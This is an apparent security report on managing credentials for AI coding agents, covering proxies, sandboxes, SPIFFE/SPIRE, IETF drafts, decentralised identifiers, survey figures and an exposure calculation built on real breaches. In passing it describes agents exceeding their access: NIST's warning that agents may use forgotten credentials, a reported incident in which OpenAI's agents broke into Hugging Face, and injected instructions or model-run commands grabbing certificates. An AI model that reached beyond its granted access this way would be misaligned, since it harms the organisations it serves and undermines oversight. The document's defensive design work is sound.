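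With a proxy, the agent can't print the token, commit it or carry it to another machine. It can still do anything the proxy permits, so a proxy that forwards every request gives a hijacked agent the token's full power for as long as the agent can reach the proxy. The rules in step 3 therefore matter as much as hiding the token. A proxy also has to understand the service's protocol, so one built for web requests won't help with a direct database connection. Dana can also bypass the proxy's protection by pasting a key into the conversation. NIST points out that software could request a password through MCP's elicitation feature, which is meant for getting more information from the user during a task, despite the protocol's warning against using it for sensitive information.

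On most laptops, running the whole agent in a separate account or a sandbox, with a proxy for the one or two services it needs, would put most of the credentials in the table out of its reach, many more than using the keychain alone.

### The case for local management

With keys on each laptop, all 200 agents would keep working through an outage of the identity provider. Their queries would stop only if the test database or the connection to it failed. One administrator's mistake also cannot lock everyone out, and a thief cannot forge tokens for the whole company by stealing one signing key.

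Local keys also work without a connection to an identity provider, so an agent can query a test database on the same laptop while offline or inside a closed network. This matters more when the model also runs on the laptop, because most coding agents call a model over the internet and stop working if they lose the connection.

Dana can also set up local credentials without a central team approving a role, though she may need administrator rights on her laptop to create a second account or install a sandbox. This is useful for a two-person company, which may have no directory and no one to run it, or a research group that may need an agent for a single afternoon. Where registration takes weeks, a well-confined agent with its own key and narrow permissions is safer than one that uses a colleague's login in the meantime.

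Finally, a stolen laptop exposes only the credentials it holds, whereas a compromised central service affects everyone. If each of the 200 laptops has its own pair of keys, a thief who takes Dana's gets two keys, and the company can cancel both without affecting the other laptops. The company loses this advantage if it takes the easier route of putting the same two keys on every laptop. One theft then exposes the access of all 200, and the company has to replace the keys everywhere at once. The advantage also depends on each laptop holding only a few credentials.

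Replacing keys is the weak point even when every laptop has its own. An administrator who wants to change 400 keys has to reach 200 machines, some of them switched off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a 2026 survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. SANS found that 92% of organisations fail to replace machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, for fear of breaking the accounts that use them. The figure covers all machine credentials, not just agents' keys, but a script that breaks after a key change is just as much of a problem on a laptop.

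### NIST's objections to local user accounts

In NIST's August post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo object to running agents under a person's local account, first because it allows impersonation. Banks and hospitals need records that a person can't plausibly disown, a property called non-repudiation. A shared account removes this property because Dana can truthfully deny doing what the agent did in her name, and can also blame the agent for her own mistakes.

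They also object to broad access. NIST worries that an agent with a loosely worded goal will try tools and data its owner never intended it to use. It warns that even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The post gives no example or measurement to support this last claim. The risk is still a good reason to clear old keys off a laptop before confining the agent on it, since a key Dana has forgotten is unlikely to be on anyone's block list.

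Local deployment also leaves gaps in the central record and encourages people to store static keys in local files, where NIST says they are often unprotected.

NIST's remedies mostly improve local deployment rather than end it. A local agent should have its own identity and run in a hardened harness, perhaps with a tightly controlled container (a packaged environment with restricted access to files and the network) for running code and terminal commands. Short-lived tokens that work for a single service should replace static keys. Where possible, NIST would also use the DPoP standard to tie each token to a private key. The agent's software signs a small proof for every request, and the service refuses any token sent without a proof from the matching key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

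A separate account, a sandbox and locally generated keys would address most of the objections about impersonation, overly broad access and credentials stored in files. Dana's company would still need someone to compile a list of agents from 200 laptops and keep it current, and a service to issue short-lived tokens. NIST's objections therefore apply strongly to agents that use Dana's account, but much less to local enforcement itself.

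### Keys in public code and configuration files

The largest measurement of leaked keys comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets and so has an interest in the result. The company scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub for the known formats of particular services' keys, and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. A second machine-learning filter removes strings that only look like secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the second filter so that the years are comparable.

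Public commits grew by about 43% in the same year, probably in part because of AI tools. The number of secrets per commit fell slightly, so the rise in secrets doesn't show that people became more careless.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in agents' MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it tested them. The company partly blames the set-up guides for popular MCP servers, which show users how to put a key directly in the file or the start-up command. Its report doesn't give the number of files examined, so the figures can't show how often such a file leaks a key. In early 2026 the company also found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had just become very popular.

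GitGuardian's comparison of AI-assisted and other code needs more caution. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret in 2025, against 1.5% of all public commits. But its monthly figures for Claude Code commits peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 by December, roughly the rate for commits by people alone. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, so the two sets of figures must count something differently, and the report doesn't explain what. Commits with Claude Code also contained about twice as many lines for much of the year, which gave each one more room for a mistake. The December rate is probably the better guide to 2026, and the general claim that AI code leaks twice as many secrets is out of date.

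GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it scanned, compared with 5.6% of public ones, though the internal sample presumably comes from its customers, who may not be typical. The company also analysed data from 6,943 computers that malware had searched for keys in late 2025. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so Dana could delete a key from one settings file and leave about seven copies for her agent to find. However, all the computers had installed an infected package, and 59% were servers that build and test code, so the figures are only a rough guide to developers' laptops.

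Leaked keys also often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that had worked in 2022 and found in January 2026 that over 64% still worked. Their owners may not know about the leak, or may fear that replacing the key will break something.

### How many agents share keys?

Otsuka and colleagues quote a figure of 45.6% for organisations running agents on shared keys, but the figure's meaning has changed as sources have repeated it. The news site Claw Times traces it through VentureBeat to a survey of 919 people by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the share that depend on shared keys when agents authenticate *to each other*. If that wording is right, the figure is little evidence about how an agent authenticates to a database. A separate Gravitee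 press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, describes a December 2025 survey of 750 managers that is easy to mistake for the source.

Other surveys from 2026 give a rough check, though most of their sponsors also sell something relevant. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other). *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey paid for by the agent-identity company Aembit, which also helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey with Strata, which sells identity software. *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a survey by the password-manager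 company 1Password. The publisher VentureBeat ran its own survey for *The agent security gap*, and *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) summarises the results.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postman | Nearly 9,000 people | About 30% let agents use the same credentials as other programs; about a third give each agent its own identity |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January | 43% use shared service accounts; 31% let agents run under a person's identity |
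| Cloud Security Alliance and Strata | Over 285 IT and security professionals | 44% use or plan to use static keys for agents |
| VentureBeat | 107 people at companies with over 100 staff, June | 69% have agents that share credentials; 32% give each agent its own limited identity |
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies, May and June | 40% of developers give agents lasting access; about a quarter write credentials into scripts or settings files |

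Survey results for credential sharing range from 30% to 69%, seemingly mostly because the questions differ. A company with ten properly registered agents and one on a shared key might count as sharing in one survey and not in another. VentureBeat's sample is small enough that its 69% could be off by about nine points through chance alone, even if it had picked respondents at random. The Cloud Security Alliance says 44% "use or plan to use" static keys, while Strata (2026) describes the same figure on its own site as the share that rely on them.

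The surveys agree more closely on how many organisations give agents their own identity than they do on shared keys. Postman and VentureBeat both found about a third, and Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives 36% from the Aembit survey, where respondents could choose several answers. "About a third" is therefore more reliable than any of the figures for shared keys, although it may include companies that give only some of their agents their own identity.

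All of these findings rely on what staff reported rather than on inspections of their systems, and the staff may not know. In the Aembit survey, a third of respondents couldn't say how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. Dana's company could get a better answer about its own agents by using the test database's logs to count how many laptops present the same key.

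## Can identity be issued centrally and checked locally?

A directory lets Dana's company switch off an agent in one place, while keys on each laptop keep working when the identity provider fails. Workload identity combines the two designs. A central server defines the identities and signs credentials for them. A program on each machine identifies the process requesting a credential, and the service that receives the credential checks it without contacting the server.

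The best-established way to issue identity centrally and check it locally is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of standards whose reference implementation is SPIRE. A program's SPIFFE name starts with a trust domain, typically one organisation or part of one, and ends with a path such as "coding-agent/dana". The program proves its name with a signed JWT or an X.509 certificate, the format websites use to identify themselves to browsers.

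### From the laptop to the database

SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on every machine. (The project calls the helper an agent, though it contains no model.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the procedure on a rented Amazon server. On Dana's laptop it would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers the coding agent at the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name with selectors, the properties a process must have to receive that name, such as running under a certain user account from a certain file. The entry also specifies the machine.
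2. The helper on Dana's laptop proves which machine it is on. It can use a private key in the laptop's security chip, or a join token, a secret from the server that works only once. The server checks this evidence and gives the helper a certificate of its own. This is machine attestation.
3. The helper connects with that certificate and downloads only the entries that apply to Dana's laptop. It creates a key pair for each entry, has the server sign a certificate for the public key, and caches the result.
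4. Dana starts the coding agent at 10:20. The harness connects to the helper through a Unix domain socket and asks for its identity, without presenting a password or key.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the socket, and looks up that process's account, file path and other properties. If they match an entry, the helper hands over the cached certificate and its private key. This is process attestation.
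6. The harness opens an encrypted connection to the test database. Both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The database checks the agent's certificate against the SPIRE server's public key, which it already has.

The harness starts with no secret in a settings file, which removes the weakest part of the per-machine design. The database can check the certificate by itself because the server publishes its public keys in advance and replaces them automatically, according to a technical guide from Evertrust, which sells certificate software. The server can tell 200 laptops apart because each helper receives only its own machine's entries.

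However, SPIRE is easier to use on cloud servers than on laptops. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can each confirm the identity of the machines they rent out, and SPIRE has plug-ins that check with them. Laptops have no such provider, so the company must either deliver 200 join tokens or already have a certificate or a chip-held key on every machine, as companies that manage their laptops centrally often do.

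### What keeps working when the server fails

How long agents can keep working after the server fails depends on the certificate lifetime an administrator chose. If certificates last an hour and each helper renews them after half an hour, every agent has between 30 and 60 minutes left at the time of the failure.

| Step | Where it happens | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent or changing its entry | Server | Stops at once |
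| Attesting a new laptop | Server and helper | Stops at once |
| Renewing a certificate | Server and helper | Stops at once |
| Giving a newly started process its certificate | Helper | Continues for 30 to 60 minutes, from the cache |
| Checking a certificate | Database | Continues until the certificate expires |

All 200 agents would keep access to the database for the first half-hour and lose it by the end of the hour. With the purely central design's twenty-minute tokens, about 50 would have stopped within five minutes.

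There are two exceptions. Evertrust notes that a program requests each JWT for a particular audience and that the server has to sign it. An agent that needs a token for a new service during the outage therefore probably can't get one. In SPIFFE's start-up sequence, the helper opens its socket only after it has fetched certificates from the server, so if Dana restarts her laptop during the outage, her agent may have no identity until the server returns.

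As with access tokens, a certificate's validity period delays revocation. After an administrator deletes the agent's entry, the database may keep accepting the existing certificate for up to an hour, unless someone also configures the database to refuse it.

A certificate also contains no permissions, which Otsuka and colleagues list as SPIFFE's main limitation. The database therefore needs its own list of what each name may do, or it must require an access token as well. If a company gets its certificates from SPIRE and its access tokens from an identity provider, the agent's access depends on two central services, either of which can fail.

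### What the certificate leaves out

The helper checks facts the operating system can report, which don't include the agent's instructions. Suppose Dana's agent reads an issue report containing a malicious instruction and follows it. The process still runs under the same account and from the same file, so the helper will keep giving it certificates. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as authenticating "the container and not the content". Evidence about the model's weights or prompt would have to come from another source.

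Two agents can also end up with the same identity. If the company runs a coding agent and a reviewing agent in the same container under the same account, and the selectors specify only the container and account, both processes match the same entry. The database then can't distinguish their queries. Giving each agent its own account, and selectors that specify that account, would fix this.

Selectors can't separate two agents that run inside a single process, because the operating system treats them as one process. This happens when a harness starts a sub-agent by opening a second conversation with the model. IETF minutes from July 2026 record a presentation by Karthik Rampalli on a closely related problem, in which sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them and every request appears to come from that first agent. A participant asked how agents could share a credential that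 requires proof of a private key. Inside one process, they can share it easily because the harness holds the key and signs for every conversation.

The socket creates another risk on a laptop, because a shell command that the model writes normally runs under the same account as the harness. If the entry requires only that account, the command can connect to the helper's socket and collect the certificate and private key. The company should therefore run the model's commands under a different account or have the sandbox block access to the socket.

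### WIMSE and the AIMS draft

SPIFFE's certificates work best on a direct connection. Companies often put a proxy or load balancer in front of a database, and the encrypted connection ends there, so the database receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. An IETF working group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), is standardising ways to carry the agent's identity past the proxy. In one, the agent signs a new proof token for each request, much as in DPoP. The token includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's identity token, and a proxy can pass it along unchanged.

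None of the group's main documents is finished. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), which describes the overall design, reached version 08 in July 2026. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell et al., 2026), which defines the certificate and token formats, was at version 02 that month and in the group's last round of comments. According to the July minutes, someone complained that the two documents had diverged, and a chair replied that the architecture document was bound to lag. In September, morganLR and Campbell (2026) were still discussing version 02 of the proof-token draft on the group's mailing list.

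Work on how one organisation should find another's public keys is at an earlier stage. The architecture does not cover it, and as of July the group had not adopted a separate proposal on it. One participant also asked what a relationship between two trust domains would mean for authorization.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues at companies including Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI, applies all this to AI agents. It starts from the claim that an agent is a workload (a running program) that happens to consult a language model, and so needs no new protocol. Its model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is, despite its name, a set of functions that several products could share.

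Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and credentials that expire. The agent uses these credentials instead of a static key to request an access token from an OAuth authorization server. The token names both the agent and Dana. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, but they also let services subscribe to security notices. A service notified that a grant has been withdrawn must stop relying on cached decisions. This would close most of the hour-long gap if the notice arrives.

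AIMS also forbids giving the model access to any credential, because injected text could cause it to reveal one. In *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, a message to the mailing list, Bu (2026) argues for separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans in natural language. If the planner were confused, the credential component's narrower rules would still limit what it could do. The local proxy that adds the real token to Dana's requests already works this way.

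The draft moved quickly through the IETF's process. Version 03 appeared on 6 July 2026, and by 9 September the working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft under the group's own name, as the IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues shows. Several parts of version 03 were still thin:

- Someone or something has to turn "fix the rounding error" into a list of permissions before the agent requests a token. The draft puts this step out of scope.
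- A click on "allow" in the harness doesn't count as authorization, so the authorization server must record Dana's approval. The suggested protocol can send a prompt to her phone, but Kasselman and colleagues admit that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task.
- The draft leaves each company to choose what evidence about the agent and its machine to check before issuing a credential.
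- Policy, compliance and security considerations together take up less than two pages.

Some participants in the July meeting objected to the premise. One declined to support the draft, saying it conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would qualify. The premise holds for the agent on Dana's laptop, because the helper has a process to inspect. It is weaker for an agent that Dana configures on another company's website, because her employer can't inspect the machine there and the agent may be one of thousands that share a process.

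*Assembly Required*, an IDPro article by one of the draft's authors, argues that the field has plenty of standards but an "assembly gap" in putting them together. That is fair for OAuth and SPIFFE, which companies already use widely, but the article also counts WIMSE, which is still unfinished, among the finished standards.

Some companies already support workload identity federation, in which an outside service accepts a credential from the customer's own issuer and returns a short-lived token, so the customer doesn't have to store a static key. Dana's harness could call a hosted model this way. IETF (2026) minutes from June link to setup instructions for OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data company. In July a chair said the three versions differ and suggested the group look into it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related proposal from Anthropic in August, is still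 an individual draft.

### Identity without a shared directory

A service can check a SPIFFE certificate only if it already has the public keys for the certificate's trust domain. Suppose the rounding error comes from a library that Dana's company bought, and her agent needs to ask the supplier's support agent for a corrected version. The two companies share no directory, and the supplier has no record of Dana's agent.

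Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials are meant for this kind of meeting. A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner creates without needing an account at an identity provider. Anyone can look up a public document for the name, which lists the owner's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the owner of such a name. Three parties take part:

- Dana's company is the issuer. It signs a credential stating that her agent may request library updates on the company's behalf until Friday.
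- The agent is the holder. It keeps the credential in a wallet, a program that stores credentials and keys.
- The supplier is the verifier. It looks up the company's public key, checks the signature and the date, and makes the agent prove that it holds the private key for its own name.

The result resembles a capability that a stranger can check.

SpruceID, which sells software for such credentials, argued for them in its *Comments on Concept Paper*, submitted to NIST in April 2026. It says that OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards don't fully support permissions that an agent can take from one organisation to another, chains of delegation, or offline checks. It also objects that, with OAuth as MCP uses it, a person may have to approve each new connection. SpruceID proposes giving the agent a lasting identity and separate, short-lived credentials for each task. If the agent needed more permissions,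 it would ask a human, or another agent that a human had authorized to approve such requests.

SpruceID gives no measurements in its letter, but it asks NIST to build a demonstration in which an agent works across several organisations. NIST would use it to compare the security, scalability and running costs of ordinary OAuth delegation with those of credentials held in a wallet, which would be more useful than further letters from either side.

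A second comment to NIST, astral100's *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), reports that more than 40 autonomous agents already have lasting identities, using decentralised identifiers, on the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. The comment's primary author is an AI agent called Astral. An agent on the protocol can move to another hosting company and keep its name, handle and data. Under a community scheme, the agent publishes a record that names its operator, and the operator publishes a matching one. Outsiders trust the claim only if both records exist, and either party can withdraw it by deleting its own record.

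This is decent evidence that agents can keep portable names, but we can learn little from it about payments or company data, because the 40 agents mostly post and reply. The network is also partly centralised, since its most common type of identifier, which Astral uses, depends on a shared directory that Bluesky set up.

Revocation is harder, because if Dana resigns on Wednesday, the credential in her agent's wallet still has a valid signature and doesn't expire until Friday. SpruceID handles this with a status list. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a list of bits and publishes the list, and the verifier downloads it and checks that credential's bit. At one bit each, a list for a million credentials takes up about 125 kilobytes. Because the verifier downloads the whole list, the issuer doesn't learn which credential the verifier is checking.

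The supplier still needs a recent copy of the list. If it downloads the list once a day, Dana's agent could keep its access for up to a day after she leaves. If the site that hosts the list is down, the supplier has to either refuse valid credentials or risk accepting revoked ones. Decentralised names don't remove this conflict between offline checking and prompt revocation, which SPIFFE certificates also have.

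Deciding which issuers to trust is the more serious problem. Anyone can create an identifier, name it after Dana's company and sign credentials with it. The supplier can verify the signature and still not know whether the real company made it. SpruceID therefore includes trust registries, which list recognised issuers, and suggests that a blockchain could hold some of them. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered the list, but somebody still has to decide who belongs on it. Whoever decides does much the same job for a group of companies as a directory administrator does for one. SpruceID also wants each organisation to manage its agents' keys centrally, so each company still has central control of its own.

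NIST seems unconvinced by decentralised identifiers so far. Its August post, written after the comment period, doesn't mention them and names SPIFFE, OAuth 2.0 and WIMSE among the standards to build on.

Decentralised identifiers would add little for Dana's company and its supplier, because the two already have a contract and could exchange public keys as part of it. Verifiable credentials look more useful when an agent deals with many new organisations that all recognise the same issuer, such as a government office that registers companies.

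### The coding agent in a combined design

Dana's company could keep its directory and identity provider, add SPIRE for the laptops, and leave the sandbox and harness rules where they are. The decisions would then fall as follows:

| Decision | Where it is made | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does this agent exist, and who is responsible for it? | Directory | At registration |
| Is this Dana's laptop? | SPIRE server | When the helper first connects |
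| Is this process the coding agent? | Helper on the laptop | When the process asks for its identity |
| May it read the test database for Dana? | Identity provider | When the agent asks for an access token |
| May this tool call run? | Harness and sandbox | At each call |
| Are the credentials valid, and do they cover this query? | Test database | At each connection or query |
| Which other companies' agents may connect? | Administrator's list of trusted issuers | Before first contact |

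At 10:20 the harness gets its certificate from the helper. It uses the certificate and Dana's sign-in to obtain a twenty-minute token for reading the test database. The harness then checks each query the model proposes before sending it. The model never receives the certificate's private key or the token.

If the identity provider fails, Dana's agent can read the database for at most another twenty minutes. If the SPIRE server fails, the agent can keep renewing its token until its certificate expires, which takes 30 to 60 minutes. The company could let the test database accept the certificate alone, with a local rule that the coding agent may only read. The agent would then keep working through a short outage of the identity provider, but the database would no longer have proof that Dana had signed in. That is acceptable for test data but not for customer records.

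## Which design loses more when a credential is stolen?

With separate keys on every laptop, Dana's company should expect several small thefts a year. With a directory, it has a small chance of one theft that exposes every agent at once. On plausible numbers, the company would lose more in an average year with local keys, but more in its worst year with a directory. Both results depend heavily on how soon somebody notices the theft.

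### A rough calculation

Exposure to theft depends on three quantities:

exposure per year = thefts per year × access rights reached × days until withdrawal

An access right here means one agent's permission to use one service. If a company has 200 laptops, each running one agent that uses five services, it has 1,000 access rights. An access-day is one day in which a thief can use one access right. All the inputs below are illustrative, not measured.

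Suppose thieves or malware compromise four laptops a year. Each laptop has its own five keys, and the company takes 30 days to notice each compromise and withdraw the keys. The expected exposure is 4 × 5 × 30 = 600 access-days a year, or 150 per compromised laptop.

In the central design, the worst theft is of the identity provider's signing key, because the thief can forge tokens for every agent. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, the theft has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, and the provider withdraws the key within two days. The expected exposure is only 0.005 × 1,000 × 2 = 10 access-days a year, but a single theft would expose 2,000.

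Thieves will still take laptops. If they copy the agents' tokens and each token lasts an hour, four thefts a year add about 0.8 access-days (4 × 5 × 1/24).

| Theft (all inputs illustrative) | Thefts per year | Access rights reached | Days until withdrawal | Expected access-days per year | Access-days in one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with its own five keys | 4 | 5 | 30 | 600 | 150 |
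| Laptop with five keys that all 200 share | 4 | 1,000 | 30 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Directory's signing key | 0.005 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 2,000 |
| One-hour tokens copied from a laptop | 4 | 5 | 1/24 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Putting the same five keys on every laptop removes the local design's main advantage, and the second row shows the cost. Each case costs fifteen times as much as the theft of the signing key, and the company should expect four a year, compared with one signing-key theft every 200 years. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, many research workloads had shared one credential, which OpenAI removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

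Counting access rights is only a crude measure of the damage from a theft. If all 200 agents may read the same test database, a thief with one key can read the same tables as a thief with 200. Shared keys do the most extra damage where agents need different permissions, because the shared key must carry every permission that any of them needs. The count of 1,000 for a signing key is probably too low, because the thief can also forge tokens for Dana or an administrator.

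### Which inputs matter most

The assumed 0.5% annual chance of a stolen signing key is the least certain input, because there are probably too few public cases to estimate it. But the comparison doesn't depend much on it. The chance would have to reach about 30% a year, sixty times the assumed figure, before the directory's expected exposure matched that of separate local keys.

The 30-day assumption matters much more. If the company withdrew a stolen laptop's keys within one day, local keys would give attackers 20 access-days a year, compared with about 11 for the directory. At 13 hours, the two would be about equal. To act that fast, the company needs an alert that a laptop is missing or infected and a current list of the keys on it. Keeping such a list is already part of a directory's job. Without one, 30 days may be too optimistic, given how many leaked keys keep working for years. If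 nobody noticed the thefts for a year, the total for local keys would rise from 600 access-days to 7,300.

The figure of 0.8 for stolen tokens is also optimistic, because it applies only if the thief copies the tokens and leaves. Malware that stays on Dana's laptop can wait for her to sign in and then request new tokens as her agent does. A thief who copies the agent's private key from an ordinary file may be able to do the same from another machine. This access lasts until someone disables the agent's entry, however short each token's life is. If one theft in four gave this kind of access and went unnoticed for 30 days, the directory's total would rise from about 11 access-days a year to about 161. If all four did, it would be about 610, slightly worse than local keys. Short-lived tokens therefore help most against a thief who copies only the tokens, and the company still has to detect a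 thief who can request new ones.

### A stolen signing key

In 2023 a group that analysts link to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens that let it read other people's email. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the group reached accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

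This is much slower than the two days in the calculation. The State Department told Microsoft about the intrusion on 16 June. Microsoft invalidated the key eight days later and had cleared the credentials derived from it by 27 June. At six weeks instead of two days, Dana's company would lose 42,000 access-days if the signing key were stolen, and the expected loss would rise from 10 to 210 access-days a year. That is still below the 600 for local keys, but the worst case is now larger than the loss from one theft of a shared key.

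Even six weeks may be too short, because by the end of the review Microsoft had not established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and after a major outage linked to that work, Microsoft stopped replacing them. So, as on laptops, fear of breaking something kept an old key valid, but this one could give access to essentially any account on Microsoft's email service.

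The group used only a tiny part of that reach. The 1,000 access rights in the calculation are also only what a thief *could* use, and a thief who steals a large provider's key may have no interest in Dana's company. But a company that rents its identity provider can't withdraw the provider's signing key, and it may not learn it is a victim unless the provider tells it. In the group's attack, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

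A central design gives good evidence only to those who can read its logs. The State Department noticed the intrusion through a log of mailbox access, which was available only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers supply logs of access to customers' business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

The Board's other recommendations would reduce particular terms in the calculation:

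- A provider can use a separate signing key for each customer. Dana's company could apply the same idea to its own agents, with five keys that each cover 200 access rights. The worst case would fall from 2,000 access-days to 400. The expected figure would stay at 10, because there would be five keys to steal, and one thief could take all five if they were in the same place.
- Automatic replacement, for example every month, limits how long a stolen key works when nobody notices the theft. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys.
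- The provider can record each token it issues and check tokens against that record when someone uses them. A forged token has no entry, so the check fails. Google told the Board that it relies on such tokens as much as possible. However, services that check tokens this way depend on the record being available, and the Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

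### Tokens that a supplier holds

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, kept tokens that let the agent reach those companies' other systems, such as Salesforce, which holds customer records and support requests. In August 2025 a thief used the tokens to copy companies' data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

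*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports from Google's investigation that the thief was active from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse. The thief also used separate tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August, and Google did not revoke those until around 28 August, after finding that the theft extended beyond Salesforce.

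Drift had the reach of a central service, and its credentials lasted much longer than an hour. The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, so shortening the lifetime of the access tokens alone wouldn't have ended the thief's access. A company can run its own directory carefully and still be exposed in this way through every supplier whose agent holds a token for the company's data.

The incident also allows a direct comparison of the two ways to withdraw access. For the connections that used OAuth, Salesloft replaced its centrally managed client keys, which invalidated all the affected tokens together. Some customers had connected Drift to other applications with API keys they managed themselves. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices, told each of them to revoke those keys at the other application. Salesloft couldn't do it for them, so the speed of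 withdrawal depended on how quickly hundreds of separate administrators read the notice.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, benefited from the central method because Salesloft cut off the stolen tokens on 20 August, before telling Cloudflare about the theft on the 23rd. But this was too late to save the data. The thief had first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on the 17th, in just over three minutes.

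A measure based on days is poorly suited to a three-minute theft. Access-days work reasonably well for a thief who reads new email every morning, but much less well for one who copies a database once and never returns. For the second kind of thief, we can ignore time and count only the access rights reached. Local keys then expose 4 × 5 = 20 access rights a year. The directory exposes the same 20 through stolen laptops, assuming that each holds a token for all five services, plus 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 through the signing key, for a slightly worse total of 25. A directory's faster withdrawal is worth little against quick copying, so the company would do better to limit what each agent can read and how much it can export.

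One theft can also lead to others. Customers had pasted credentials into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. The calculation leaves out such second thefts, so it understates the loss whenever the stolen data contains more credentials. Losses also varied widely among the 700 organisations. Elastic, a software company, found that the theft had exposed a single email account and had not affected its Salesforce records.

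The logs were still fairly useful after the theft. The thief deleted the export job at Cloudflare, but investigators reconstructed it from other records. But Cloudflare warns that companies can find it difficult to capture logs of communication between different suppliers' services. They would need those logs when an outside agent holds the stolen token.

Withdrawing access also disrupted service. Clari/Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored its core service on 16 September, leaving customers without a chat agent on their websites for eleven days. Some connections to other services were restored later. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce records, gave each one new secrets when reconnecting it, and now replaces those secrets weekly.

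### Keys from many machines at once

The calculation treats the four compromised laptops as separate events. That is reasonable for laptops lost one at a time, but not for malware in a package that many developers install. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in September that self-spreading malware had infected at least 187 packages in npm, a large public library of JavaScript code. The malware collected developers' credentials and published them on GitHub, where anyone could use them. A second, larger wave had infected 754 packages by November 26, according to Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025).

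If one infected package reached several of the company's laptops on the same day, each laptop with its own keys would add 150 access-days to the loss. With 14 laptops infected, the total would exceed the 2,000 access-days assumed for the signing key. With all 200 infected, it would be 30,000, the same as from one theft of a shared key. Separate keys prevent one stolen laptop from exposing the others, but they don't help when the same malware reaches them all. The local design therefore has a bad worst case too, and a 200-person company whose developers all work on the same code is quite likely to have the same package on most of its machines.

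The two waves differed in how quickly the stolen secrets stopped working. After the September attack, GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets no longer worked, with 37 still valid at the time of writing. GitGuardian's figures on infected computers come from the November attack, and they include thousands of secrets that still worked. GitGuardian suspects that owners had withdrawn many others before it checked. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that about 10,000 secrets were verified as valid. The same article cites the security company Wiz, which found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked on 1 December, about a week after researchers began warning of the attack.

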